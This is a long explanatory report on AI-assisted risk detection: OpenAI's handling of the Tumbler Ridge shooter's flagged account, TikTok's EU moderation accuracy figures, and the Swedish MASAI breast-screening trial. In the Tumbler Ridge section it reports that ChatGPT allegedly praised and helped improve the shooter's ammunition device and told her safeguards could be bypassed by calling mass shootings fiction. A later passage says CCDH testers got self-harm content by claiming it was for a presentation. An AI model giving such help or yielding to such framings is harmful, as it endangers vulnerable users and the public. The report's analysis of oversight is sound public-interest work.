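In June 2025 OpenAI's monitor flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her to the police.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed two family members at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which the company reported to the police.

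OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), confirmed this sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. The account of a dispute inside the company comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises. British Columbia makes further allegations in a lawsuit, which Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) covers.

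| Point | Confirmed by OpenAI | Reported by the press | Alleged by British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor found | A violation of the usage policy | Descriptions of gun violence over several days | Violent misuse |
| What staff thought | No "credible and imminent planning" | About a dozen discussed the case, and some urged a police report | Safety staff recommended contacting the police |
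| Who decided | Not stated | Management | The company's leadership, which did not act on the warning |
| What happened to the user | A ban, then a second account found after the attack | A suspension | A deactivation that left her able to continue on another account |

The province's complaint cites the Wall Street Journal as well as whistleblowers, so the last two columns are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. O'Leary's letter does not mention a disagreement.

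In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The apology does not make clear whether staff misapplied the company's standard or the standard itself was wrong.

### Why people did not report what software had found

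The monitor flagged the first account about eight months before the attack, and reviewers agreed that the user had broken the rules. A more sensitive monitor would not have changed that decision. Detection failed later, when OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users missed the second account. The ban made this failure more serious because OpenAI could then learn of any new planning only by noticing her on the new account.

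The dispute over the first account is about the human review stage, including the standard that people applied. O'Leary referred to "credible and imminent planning", while a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a report required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". These tests differ because a person can be dangerous without having written down a plan. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* quotes the public description from August 2025, which used a third phrase, an "imminent threat of serious physical harm".

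Imminence is the hardest requirement to reconcile with this case. Reviewers in June 2025 may have been right that no attack was about to happen. A test of imminence suits emergencies in which officers have to arrive within hours, but it works badly when a danger grows slowly, because the company may have no further contact with the person after banning them.

The dispute is also about who had the final say. If the press account is right, escalation moved the decision to people with more authority, but not necessarily more information about the user. The disagreement also went beyond one user. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report about a meeting where employees wanted to alert the authorities in more than the usual 15 to 30 cases a year, while the company's legal team argued for users' privacy.

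A more accurate risk score would not have settled that argument, because two people can agree that a user has a 1% chance of attacking someone and still disagree about whether that justifies a police report. A company can reduce such disputes by deciding in advance how many wrongful reports it would accept to prevent one attack. It can also seek an outside opinion when its reviewers disagree. Giansante reports in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that, after the attack, Altman and Canada's AI minister discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations.

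The reviewers could also see only some of the evidence. Van Rootselaar allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and OpenAI's reviewers would not ordinarily have access to another company's records. Police could have combined the Roblox records with the ChatGPT conversations, spoken to people who knew her and checked for guns in the home.

The contents of the chats are partly in dispute. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes two Mother Jones articles. They report that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had made "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and told her she could get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional. The dates of these exchanges matter because reviewers in June 2025 could have read only those that had already taken place. If the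 reports are accurate, a monitor should also have stopped ChatGPT's replies, so flagging the account was only a partial success.

### The revised criteria

By February 2026, OpenAI still required an imminent and credible risk but had begun to accept a wider range of evidence for it. O'Leary explained that a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a user spends several evenings describing how he would shoot his classmates at a named school, but mentions no weapon or date. A checklist that required all three details would rule out a report, but reviewers can now infer a risk from the rest of the conversation.

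Such checklists can miss many dangerous conversations. If each detail appeared in half of all dangerous conversations, independently of the others, a rule that required all three would catch one in eight of them. A rule that required at least two would catch half, but it would also flag more fiction and more empty threats, so OpenAI still needs people to judge the context.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. This is weak evidence that the criteria work, because the company already knew how the case had ended. A better test would mix the account with several hundred other old cases, hide the outcomes and ask reviewers which ones they would report. The criteria would look useful if reviewers picked this account and 20 others, but not if they picked nearly all of them.

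According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", so the work probably started before the attack. New criteria don't affect a closed case unless somebody reopens it. An organisation that lowers its threshold for reporting should therefore review recent cases that fell just below the old threshold, starting with bans for violence.

### Arguments for and against reporting more users

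One argument for a lower threshold is that the police can find out things that a chatbot company cannot. A report can give investigators a reason to compare the chat with what other people and agencies know, even if it doesn't prove that someone is dangerous. If OpenAI waits until the conversation alone establishes an imminent risk, it could fail to report cases where establishing that risk takes evidence from several sources.

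Giansante argues that AI companies lack accountability for these decisions. Canadian law requires banks to report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty, so they set their own thresholds for reporting and face no clear penalty for getting them wrong. Eby has also said that companies should not decide alone whether to report.

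The comparison with banks supports a duty to report more than a duty to call the police. In Canada, a bank's report goes to a financial intelligence agency, which can compare it with other reports before anyone contacts the customer. A similar office for AI companies could receive more reports than local police could usefully follow up with visits. Without such an office, a law that penalized companies for failing to report would give them a reason to send every doubtful case to the police, who would have to sort through them.

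The main argument against calling the police is privacy. People tell chatbots about anger and violent thoughts that they may not have told anyone else, and most of them will never act on those thoughts. If they expect to be reported to the police, some will stop sharing them. They would then lose a chance to be directed to help, and OpenAI would lose the warning signs it relies on. This effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

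Police involvement can also do serious harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

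OpenAI linked to a news report of this case to support its claim that referrals help disrupt violent plots. The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A message can look different if the chatbot suggested the subject or encouraged the user, so a referral should include both sides of the conversation. The referral may have prevented a murder or put an innocent man in custody, so the case is so far only weak evidence for or against referrals.

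### A hypothetical example of rare attacks

Because attacks are rare, every threshold looks bad in some way. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot in a year, and 20 of them discuss violence with it and will carry out a serious attack unless someone intervenes. The monitor flags all 20, along with about 10,000 other users (one in 10,000). Investigators then apply either a strict standard or a looser one.

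| | Strict standard | Lower standard |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Other people reported | 100 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 |
| Share of reports that concern a future attacker | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Future attackers not reported | 12 | 4 |

Under the strict standard, more than half of the attackers go unreported, and more than nine in ten reports are about someone who would not have attacked anyone. The lower standard results in reports on eight more attackers and 900 more harmless people. If police prevent half of the attacks they hear about, there are 225 additional wrongful reports for each additional attack prevented.

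Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to those 225 people. Many readers would accept 225 short doorstep conversations to prevent a school shooting. But if one wrongful report in ten led to weeks in custody, more than 20 harmless people would be detained for each attack prevented. A lower standard is easier to defend when officers start by quietly checking police records and firearms licences.

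The example oversimplifies by treating everyone except the 20 attackers as harmless. Some of the others may have made criminal threats or may be close to suicide, and a visit could help them or the people around them. A full count of benefits would include those cases without counting every visit as a success.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. That is a rate of more than 800 a year, compared with the 15 to 30 a year that the Wall Street Journal reported earlier. The revised criteria probably explain part of the increase, but the number of users, the monitors and how the company counts referrals may also have changed.

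Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many involved threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It gave no figures for earlier quarters and no number of users or conversations. Anyone judging the reviewers would also need to know how many cases they considered and how many they declined to report. Referring 200 of 250 cases would suggest a much lower threshold than referring 200 of 20,000.

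OpenAI publishes more exact figures on other subjects. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, and received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. The page also links to the transparency reports that the company publishes under European law.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that a new classifier for images of child abuse would flag 48% fewer images than the old one while finding about as many abusive ones. A trained reviewer can usually tell from the image whether a flag was right.

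Nobody can check a prediction of violence in the same way. If police visit a user and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the user may never have been dangerous. Arrests are an imperfect substitute because police can arrest harmless people and release dangerous ones. OpenAI could still ask the police what they found and publish how often they found a weapon, a specific plan or no sign of danger.

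Misses are easier to study, at least when the attacker's name becomes public. As it did after Tumbler Ridge, the company could search for the attacker's accounts after each attack and record whether a monitor had flagged them and what reviewers had decided. Doing this regularly would yield few cases and omit attackers who used another chatbot, but it would show at which stage the process fails. The company could also give a random sample of dismissed cases to a second group of reviewers, without revealing the first decision, to measure how often reviewers disagree, even in cases where the right decision is unknown.

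OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised to include anonymised examples, policy changes, "relevant data" and information on how well its safeguards work. But it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically. If the report gives only another total number of police referrals, readers will learn little about whether OpenAI contacts the police in the right cases.

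### What the courts may have to decide

Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence. Thirty new plaintiffs joined in September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had left mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

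British Columbia filed its own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province wants OpenAI to pay its recovery costs, including the cost of rebuilding the school. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order could affect how OpenAI handles all users' conversations, whereas damages alone would let the company decide whether to change its process.

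The courts first have to decide where the families' cases should be heard. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The company argues that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that the cases raise questions about the province's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools. British Columbia's attorney general, defending the province's choice of a California court, says the alleged decision not to report took place at OpenAI's headquarters.

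If a case goes ahead, a central question will be whether OpenAI had a duty to act once it detected the danger. Common-law courts do not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but they make exceptions for some relationships. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously endangers another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The plaintiffs could argue that a company whose staff read a user's violent messages is in a similar position. OpenAI could reply that it does not treat its users and knows much less about them than a therapist does about a patient.

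How a court defines that duty could affect how much companies monitor. If liability depends on what staff actually knew, a company can reduce its risk by reading fewer conversations. A standard based on what the company should have known would give it a reason to monitor more, which would reduce users' privacy. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a reporting standard and protecting companies that follow it in good faith.

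A court that found a duty would still have to decide whether OpenAI's standard was reasonable. The reported internal debate could help either side. Plaintiffs could cite the employees who urged a police report as evidence that the danger was foreseeable, while OpenAI could argue that a discussion among a dozen employees suggests it took the case seriously.

The plaintiffs' case is also about what ChatGPT said to the user. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs secret, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, and ordered the rest released on 8 December. According to the Canadian Press, she called ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems a "central issue". If the plaintiffs can show that those responses contributed to the attack, their case will depend less on a duty to call the police.

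Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of users' electronic communications, applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling concerned only whether the logs should stay sealed. But if other courts agree with her about the Act, companies will find it harder to cite it as a reason for not reporting a user.

For the claim that the police should have been told, the plaintiffs will probably also have to show that a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack, would have made a difference. That depends on what officers would have found and what they could lawfully have done. The evidence is mostly in Canadian police, medical and firearms records, and the chat logs cannot replace it.

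## TikTok's moderation and the European reporting rules

OpenAI decides for itself how much to publish about its police referrals. TikTok, however, must report twice a year on its moderation in the European Union (EU) under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The reports must state how accurate its moderation software is and how many people moderate alongside it.

TikTok's monitor is itself the AI system that outsiders can't inspect. Most of what it checks comes from people, whereas Claude Code's monitor checks the actions of an AI agent. Users whose videos are removed can't examine the software that removed them, and neither can most researchers, so the error rates that TikTok publishes are important evidence of how well the software works.

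### Automatic removal and human moderators

TikTok moderates automatically by default. When the software detects a violation, moderators can add context and nuance, and their feedback helps improve the software, as Euronews (2024) reported from one of the company's DSA reports. According to TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*, the company was piloting large language models to make moderation faster and more accurate.

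*TikTok continues to add users in EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the figures for the first half of 2026. The table compares them with figures for late 2025, which come partly from Social Media Today.

| EU figures | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | about 112 million | about 104 million |
| Share removed without human review | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Moderators | 3,674 | 3,738 |
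| Monthly users | 178 million | 189 million |

The number of TikTok moderators for the EU has fallen by 41% since October 2024, when it was 6,354. It had already dropped to 5,807 by December 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*.

People were involved in only about six million of the 104 million removals. That is roughly 15 per moderator per working day, but it doesn't measure their workload, because they also handle appeals and review posts they leave up.

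Removals per user fell by about an eighth between the two periods. Users may have broken the rules less often, or TikTok may have missed more violations. Because a count of removals can't show which happened, the law also requires platforms to report error rates.

### What Articles 15, 24 and 42 require

The table summarises the most relevant reporting duties. Its sources are the text of Article 15 in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

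| Article | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Online intermediaries, except most small firms, at least once a year | Moderation on their own initiative, the purposes of automated tools, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", and safeguards |
| 24 | Online platforms | Out-of-court disputes, suspensions of users who misuse the service, and a record of each moderation decision for a public database |
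| 42 | The largest platforms and search engines, twice a year | Moderators' numbers, qualifications and languages, accuracy for each official EU language, and users in each country |

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must also pay for an independent audit every year.

The act sets no minimum number of moderators, so TikTok's staff cuts did not break any numerical limit. After members of the European Parliament asked about changes at TikTok, Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, replied that platforms may automate moderation if they are open about its use and accuracy. They must still enforce their rules diligently, and qualified staff should ensure that complaints are handled fairly. A regulator who suspects that 3,738 moderators are too few therefore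 has to argue from the results of moderation, and needs informative error rates to do so.

Until recently each company reported in its own format. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, with separate parts for automated moderation, staffing and complaints. It took effect on 1 July 2025, and the first reports using it came out in February 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that researchers can now compare platforms and check each company's report against the public database.

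### About 2.5 million mistaken removals

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in late 2025 were correct. Its software made 93.8% of the 112 million removals, or about 105 million. If 2.4% of those were wrong, the software mistakenly removed about 2.5 million items in six months, or nearly 14,000 a day.

This average covers very different kinds of material. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* lists videos, livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. Adding comments probably explains most of the increase from the 27.8 million removals that TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported for the first half of that year. If the volume of everything else stayed the same, comments made up about three-quarters of the new total. In that case, if 99% of the automated comment removals were correct, an overall average of 97.6%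 would mean that only 93% of the other automated removals were correct.

TikTok's worldwide figures for videos also suggest a higher error rate. In the last quarter of 2025 the company removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the European error rate, and it includes only the mistakes that somebody found. The worldwide rate also includes removals by people and covers countries outside the EU, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

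Checking every automatic removal would be an expensive way to prevent these mistakes. With 2.4% wrong, moderators would have to check about 42 removals to find one mistake. If each check took a minute and moderators worked six productive hours a day, as in the earlier staffing calculation, the work would occupy about 2,650 people. At $20 an hour, each corrected mistake would cost about $14.

Moderators can find mistakes with less work through appeals, because users already know when a removal seems wrong to them. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed in the act's first two years. At that rate, moderators correct one mistake for every three or so appeals they read. However, users have to make the effort to complain and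 lose their posts in the meantime, so a video about yesterday's protest may be of little use by the time it is restored.

### What TikTok has meant by accuracy

TikTok has changed how it measures the accuracy of its automated moderation. In its first report under the act, TikTok (2023) treated the outcomes of users' appeals as the relevant measure. Later reports gave an accuracy of 99.1% in 2024 and 99.2% in the first half of 2025.

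An accuracy figure based on appeals can easily be too high. Suppose 24 of every 1,000 removals by the software are wrong, and half of the affected users appeal and win. If the company counts every other removal as correct, it will report an accuracy of 98.8% when the true figure is 97.6%. The apparent decline from 99.2% to 97.6% could come from a change in the measure, or from the addition of comments, even if the software didn't get worse. TikTok's statement that people or software "confirmed" the 97.6% would be more useful if the company explained who checked the decisions and how they chose which ones to check.

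The new template asks for three measures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave a post up. Precision is the share of removals that are right, and recall is the catch rate. TikTok's 97.6% is its precision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that the largest platforms reported for late 2025:

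| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is not very informative when most posts are harmless. Facebook reported that its software missed nearly half of the posts that broke the rules, yet its accuracy rounded to 100% because it correctly left up so many ordinary posts. YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% more likely reflects an unusual definition of recall than software that misses almost everything, especially since the company reported nearly 100% for advertisements.

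Another reason to doubt TikTok's recall of 93.8% is that it is identical to the share of removals that its software made without human review. TikTok may have counted only the rule-breaking posts it eventually removed and reported the software's share of them as recall.

The reported accuracy fits this explanation. Suppose TikTok removed 1,000 posts that broke the rules, 938 by software and 62 by people. At a precision of 97.6%, the software would also have removed about 23 harmless posts. It would have been right about 938 of these 1,023 posts, or 91.7%, almost exactly the 91.8% that TikTok reported. If TikTok had also counted the harmless posts it left up, the reported accuracy should have been well above 99%, since TikTok removes only about 0.5% of the videos uploaded worldwide.

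A recall figure calculated this way would leave out every harmful post that nobody found, so it would not be a catch rate. It would also rise if moderators found fewer of the violations that the software had missed, and a company that dismissed all its moderators could report a recall of 100%.

### Harmful posts that stay up

TikTok's removals, however precise, provide no information about the harmful posts that remain online, as in the earlier example with 100,000 outputs. If TikTok's moderators made no mistakes, about 109 million of its removals in late 2025 were correct. If another 10 million harmful items stayed up, its overall catch rate was about 92%. If 110 million stayed up, the rate was about 50%.

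The same problem affects another of TikTok's figures. According to Social Media Today, TikTok said in a report on hate speech that 96.3% of the rule-breaking content it removed was taken down before any user reported it. This percentage covers only removed posts, so it could be this high even if TikTok missed most hate speech.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that counts of removals and appeals cannot show whether moderation is accurate or effective, and calls for precision and recall figures. The largest platforms are now asked to report both in the template.

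TikTok could estimate its real recall with an audit sample for each language. Suppose moderators spent a minute checking each of 10,000 randomly chosen posts that were still online in each of the EU's 24 official languages. That would take 4,000 hours every six months, or the work of about six of TikTok's 3,738 moderators. If one post in 1,000 broke the rules, each sample would contain about ten such posts, enough to distinguish that language from one with ten times the rate. Qualified people would be hard to find for the smallest languages. Euronews noted in 2024 that TikTok had gaps in its coverage of Maltese and Irish.

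### Disputes outside the company

Users who disagree with TikTok can take a case to an independent dispute body. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, judges whether a platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026 and includes these results for TikTok:

| TikTok's decision | Cases reviewed | Decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a post | 83 | 41 (49%) |
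| Leave up a post | 564 | 353 (63%) |
| Leave up a post reported as hate speech (included in the row above) | 291 | 242 (83%) |

The share of TikTok's removals that are mistaken could be far below half, because people choose which decisions to dispute, and those with a strong case have more reason to do so. Suppose that 24 of 1,000 removals are mistaken, and that 12 of the users affected by those mistakes complain, as do 12 of the other 976. Half of the complaints will then succeed, even though 97.6% of the removals were right.

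Cases about posts left up are even less like a random sample. Organisations that campaign against hate speech often look for examples and submit many at once. Three of them supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 such cases that the Appeals Centre reviewed across all platforms. The Appeals Centre overturned 63% of TikTok's decisions to leave posts up, or 41% if hate speech cases are excluded.

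These selected cases are still useful for finding weak spots. One of the three organisations, the Slovak association digiQ, submitted posts that attacked Roma, migrants, religious minorities and LGBTQI+ people. Most were in Slovak and had either escaped the platforms' automatic filters or never been assessed. The Appeals Centre overturned 84% of the platforms' decisions on digiQ's cases. That gives the platforms a good reason to audit a sample of Slovak posts, although it doesn't measure how much Slovak hate speech they miss.

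The share of cases that platforms lost can also mislead. Across all platforms, the Appeals Centre decided 72% of cases by default, in the user's favour, because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Adding these to the cases it reviewed would raise the share that platforms lost from 59% to 88%, although nobody had examined the posts in the default cases.

A successful dispute doesn't necessarily change anything either, because the Appeals Centre's decisions are not binding. In the cases from the three organisations, it knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had carried out. In March 2026 the non-profit organisation International Media Support disputed TikTok's decision to leave up a video in which someone had used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Appeals Centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online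 in mid-April.

### Gaps in the harmonised data

Trujillo and colleagues compared the first reports on the common template with the public database, to which each platform must send a record of every moderation decision. The two should agree, but TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, while the database recorded only 169 million. Both numbers are higher than the 112 million removals, probably because they include milder restrictions and actions against accounts.

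TikTok also sent records late. It sent none on 36 days in the second half of 2025, and half of its records arrived more than 17.6 days after the decision, although the law requires platforms to send them "without undue delay". Trujillo and colleagues gave TikTok the lowest mark for timeliness. They gave it the highest for completeness because it filled in more details than the other platforms.

The share of automatic decisions is one of TikTok's better-supported figures. Software alone handled about 91% of the cases in its database records, close to the 93.8% in its report. Other platforms' figures are harder to reconcile. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it supposedly made them on the same day that the content appeared. A ranking of platforms by automation based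 on the database would therefore partly reflect differences in how they fill in the forms.

A more serious gap is that TikTok reported its error measures by country, although the law requires them by language. Suppose 90% of harmful posts in a country are in its main language and the rest are in a minority language. If the monitor catches 90% of the first group but only 40% of the second, the national catch rate is 85%, and a reader can't tell that the monitor misses most harmful posts in the minority language. Snapchat, which also reported by country, explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Some content, such as a short video with music and no speech, may have no language to track.

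Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check the reports before publication. Such a check would catch a country code in a column for languages, but not a measure of recall that leaves out undetected posts. To prevent the second problem, the European Commission would have to specify which posts companies count and require them to sample the posts they left up.

The European Commission discussed the quality of the data with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026. According to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, they also discussed inconsistencies between the database and the reports, and participants committed to cooperating on more accurate data.

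### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The stricter rules will soon cover part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, because 159.1 million people in the EU used its search function. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of that function, submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish more detailed transparency reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission generally gives newly designated services six months from designation to publish their first detailed report, so OpenAI's would be due at the end of February.

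Ordinary conversations with ChatGPT may fall outside these duties. The act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, but ChatGPT can answer many questions without searching the web. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. A user who describes a planned attack to ChatGPT may never trigger a web search, so the new reports might not cover the kind of conversation that OpenAI's staff debated before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

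OpenAI has to assess risks from the search service and its "related systems", which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could include chat. The same model writes the answers in both search and chat, so it would be hard to assess one thoroughly while ignoring the other. But a duty to assess chat's risks would not necessarily require OpenAI to publish chat's error rates.

OpenAI already reports under the lighter annual rules, and its report covers ordinary chat. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that the company uses both automated tools and people for moderation, and that it supplements the software with human oversight and other safeguards to reduce "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes". The letter itself doesn't specify which cases people see, how many reviewers there are or how often the software errs, and it refers readers to separate spreadsheets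 for the data.

In those spreadsheets, OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension of service, so the number of suspensions includes people who never lost access. Readers who compare that number with another company's could be comparing warnings with bans. OpenAI can also record several actions against one piece of content.

In September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested what happens when users report harmful answers from ChatGPT. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how CCDH researchers created an account for an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. They sometimes got past ChatGPT's reluctance by saying the material was for a presentation. They then reported the 20 most harmful responses separately through OpenAI's form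 for EU users.

OpenAI answered only one of the 20 reports within two weeks. Its reply came after seven days and didn't indicate which report it was about. All the reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have grouped them together, and a reviewer may have read some without replying. The test therefore doesn't show that 95% of reports go unread. But a user who gets no reply can't tell whether anyone has looked at the report, and has no decision to appeal.

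OpenAI's annual data include the median time to act on reports, but that median can be low even if many reports never get an answer, because it leaves out reports with no response time. Publishing the share of all reports that received a decision within two weeks would reveal this problem.

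## Breast screening with AI and one or two radiologists

A cancer missed at breast screening often causes symptoms later, and a cancer registry then records the diagnosis. Researchers can therefore count at least some of the misses, whereas TikTok may never find out about a harmful post that its software leaves up. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) counted such misses in a randomised experiment with about 106,000 women. It compared the usual practice of having two radiologists read each image with having a commercial AI system decide whether an image needed one radiologist or two.

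The system was Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) say they cannot share Transpara's source code because it is a commercial product. Outsiders therefore have to judge the system by its results.

### Two readers and a risk score

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) in most organised European screening programmes. If both suspect cancer, or if they disagree, a further discussion usually settles whether to call the woman back for more tests. The second reading takes a lot of work for a small gain. The trial's interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*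 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

In MASAI's control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The table shows what happened to the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group.

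| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One, with suspicious areas marked | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two, with suspicious areas marked | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Another 306 examinations got no score. When the software failed to process an image, two radiologists read it as usual.

This design has a single threshold, between 9 and 10, and a person reads every image, whatever its score. If the AI gives a low score to an image that shows cancer, one radiologist may still find it. By contrast, when Claude Code's monitor wrongly approves a command, the command runs.

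The radiologists also decided whom to call back. The AI flagged scores of 9.8 and above as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 189 of the 490 women flagged in the interim analysis, and 136 of those 189 had cancer.

### What the trial found

The hospital's image system randomly assigned each examination to a group after the X-ray. The women didn't know their group, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the best readers couldn't choose one group over the other.

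The first four rows of results come from Hernström and colleagues. The last two come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

| Result | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
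| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with only seven more false alarms. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings for that group, both in the interim analysis and in the full trial. The most this design could save is 50%, by giving every woman one reading instead of two. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate that at 50 examinations an hour, the interim reduction would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading.

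The trial removed most second readings and, at the same time, showed radiologists the scores and marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. Removing second readings alone would probably have lowered detection, so the scores and marks seem to have more than made up for it. A programme that used the score only to cut readings, and hid it from the radiologists, might not get the same results.

### Cancers found between screenings

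An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Radiologists may have missed it, or it may have grown since the screening. Counting these cancers tests how well a screening method worked for the women it cleared, who are left out of a count of cancers found at screening.

The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Before the trial began, the researchers decided to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so it narrowly passed.

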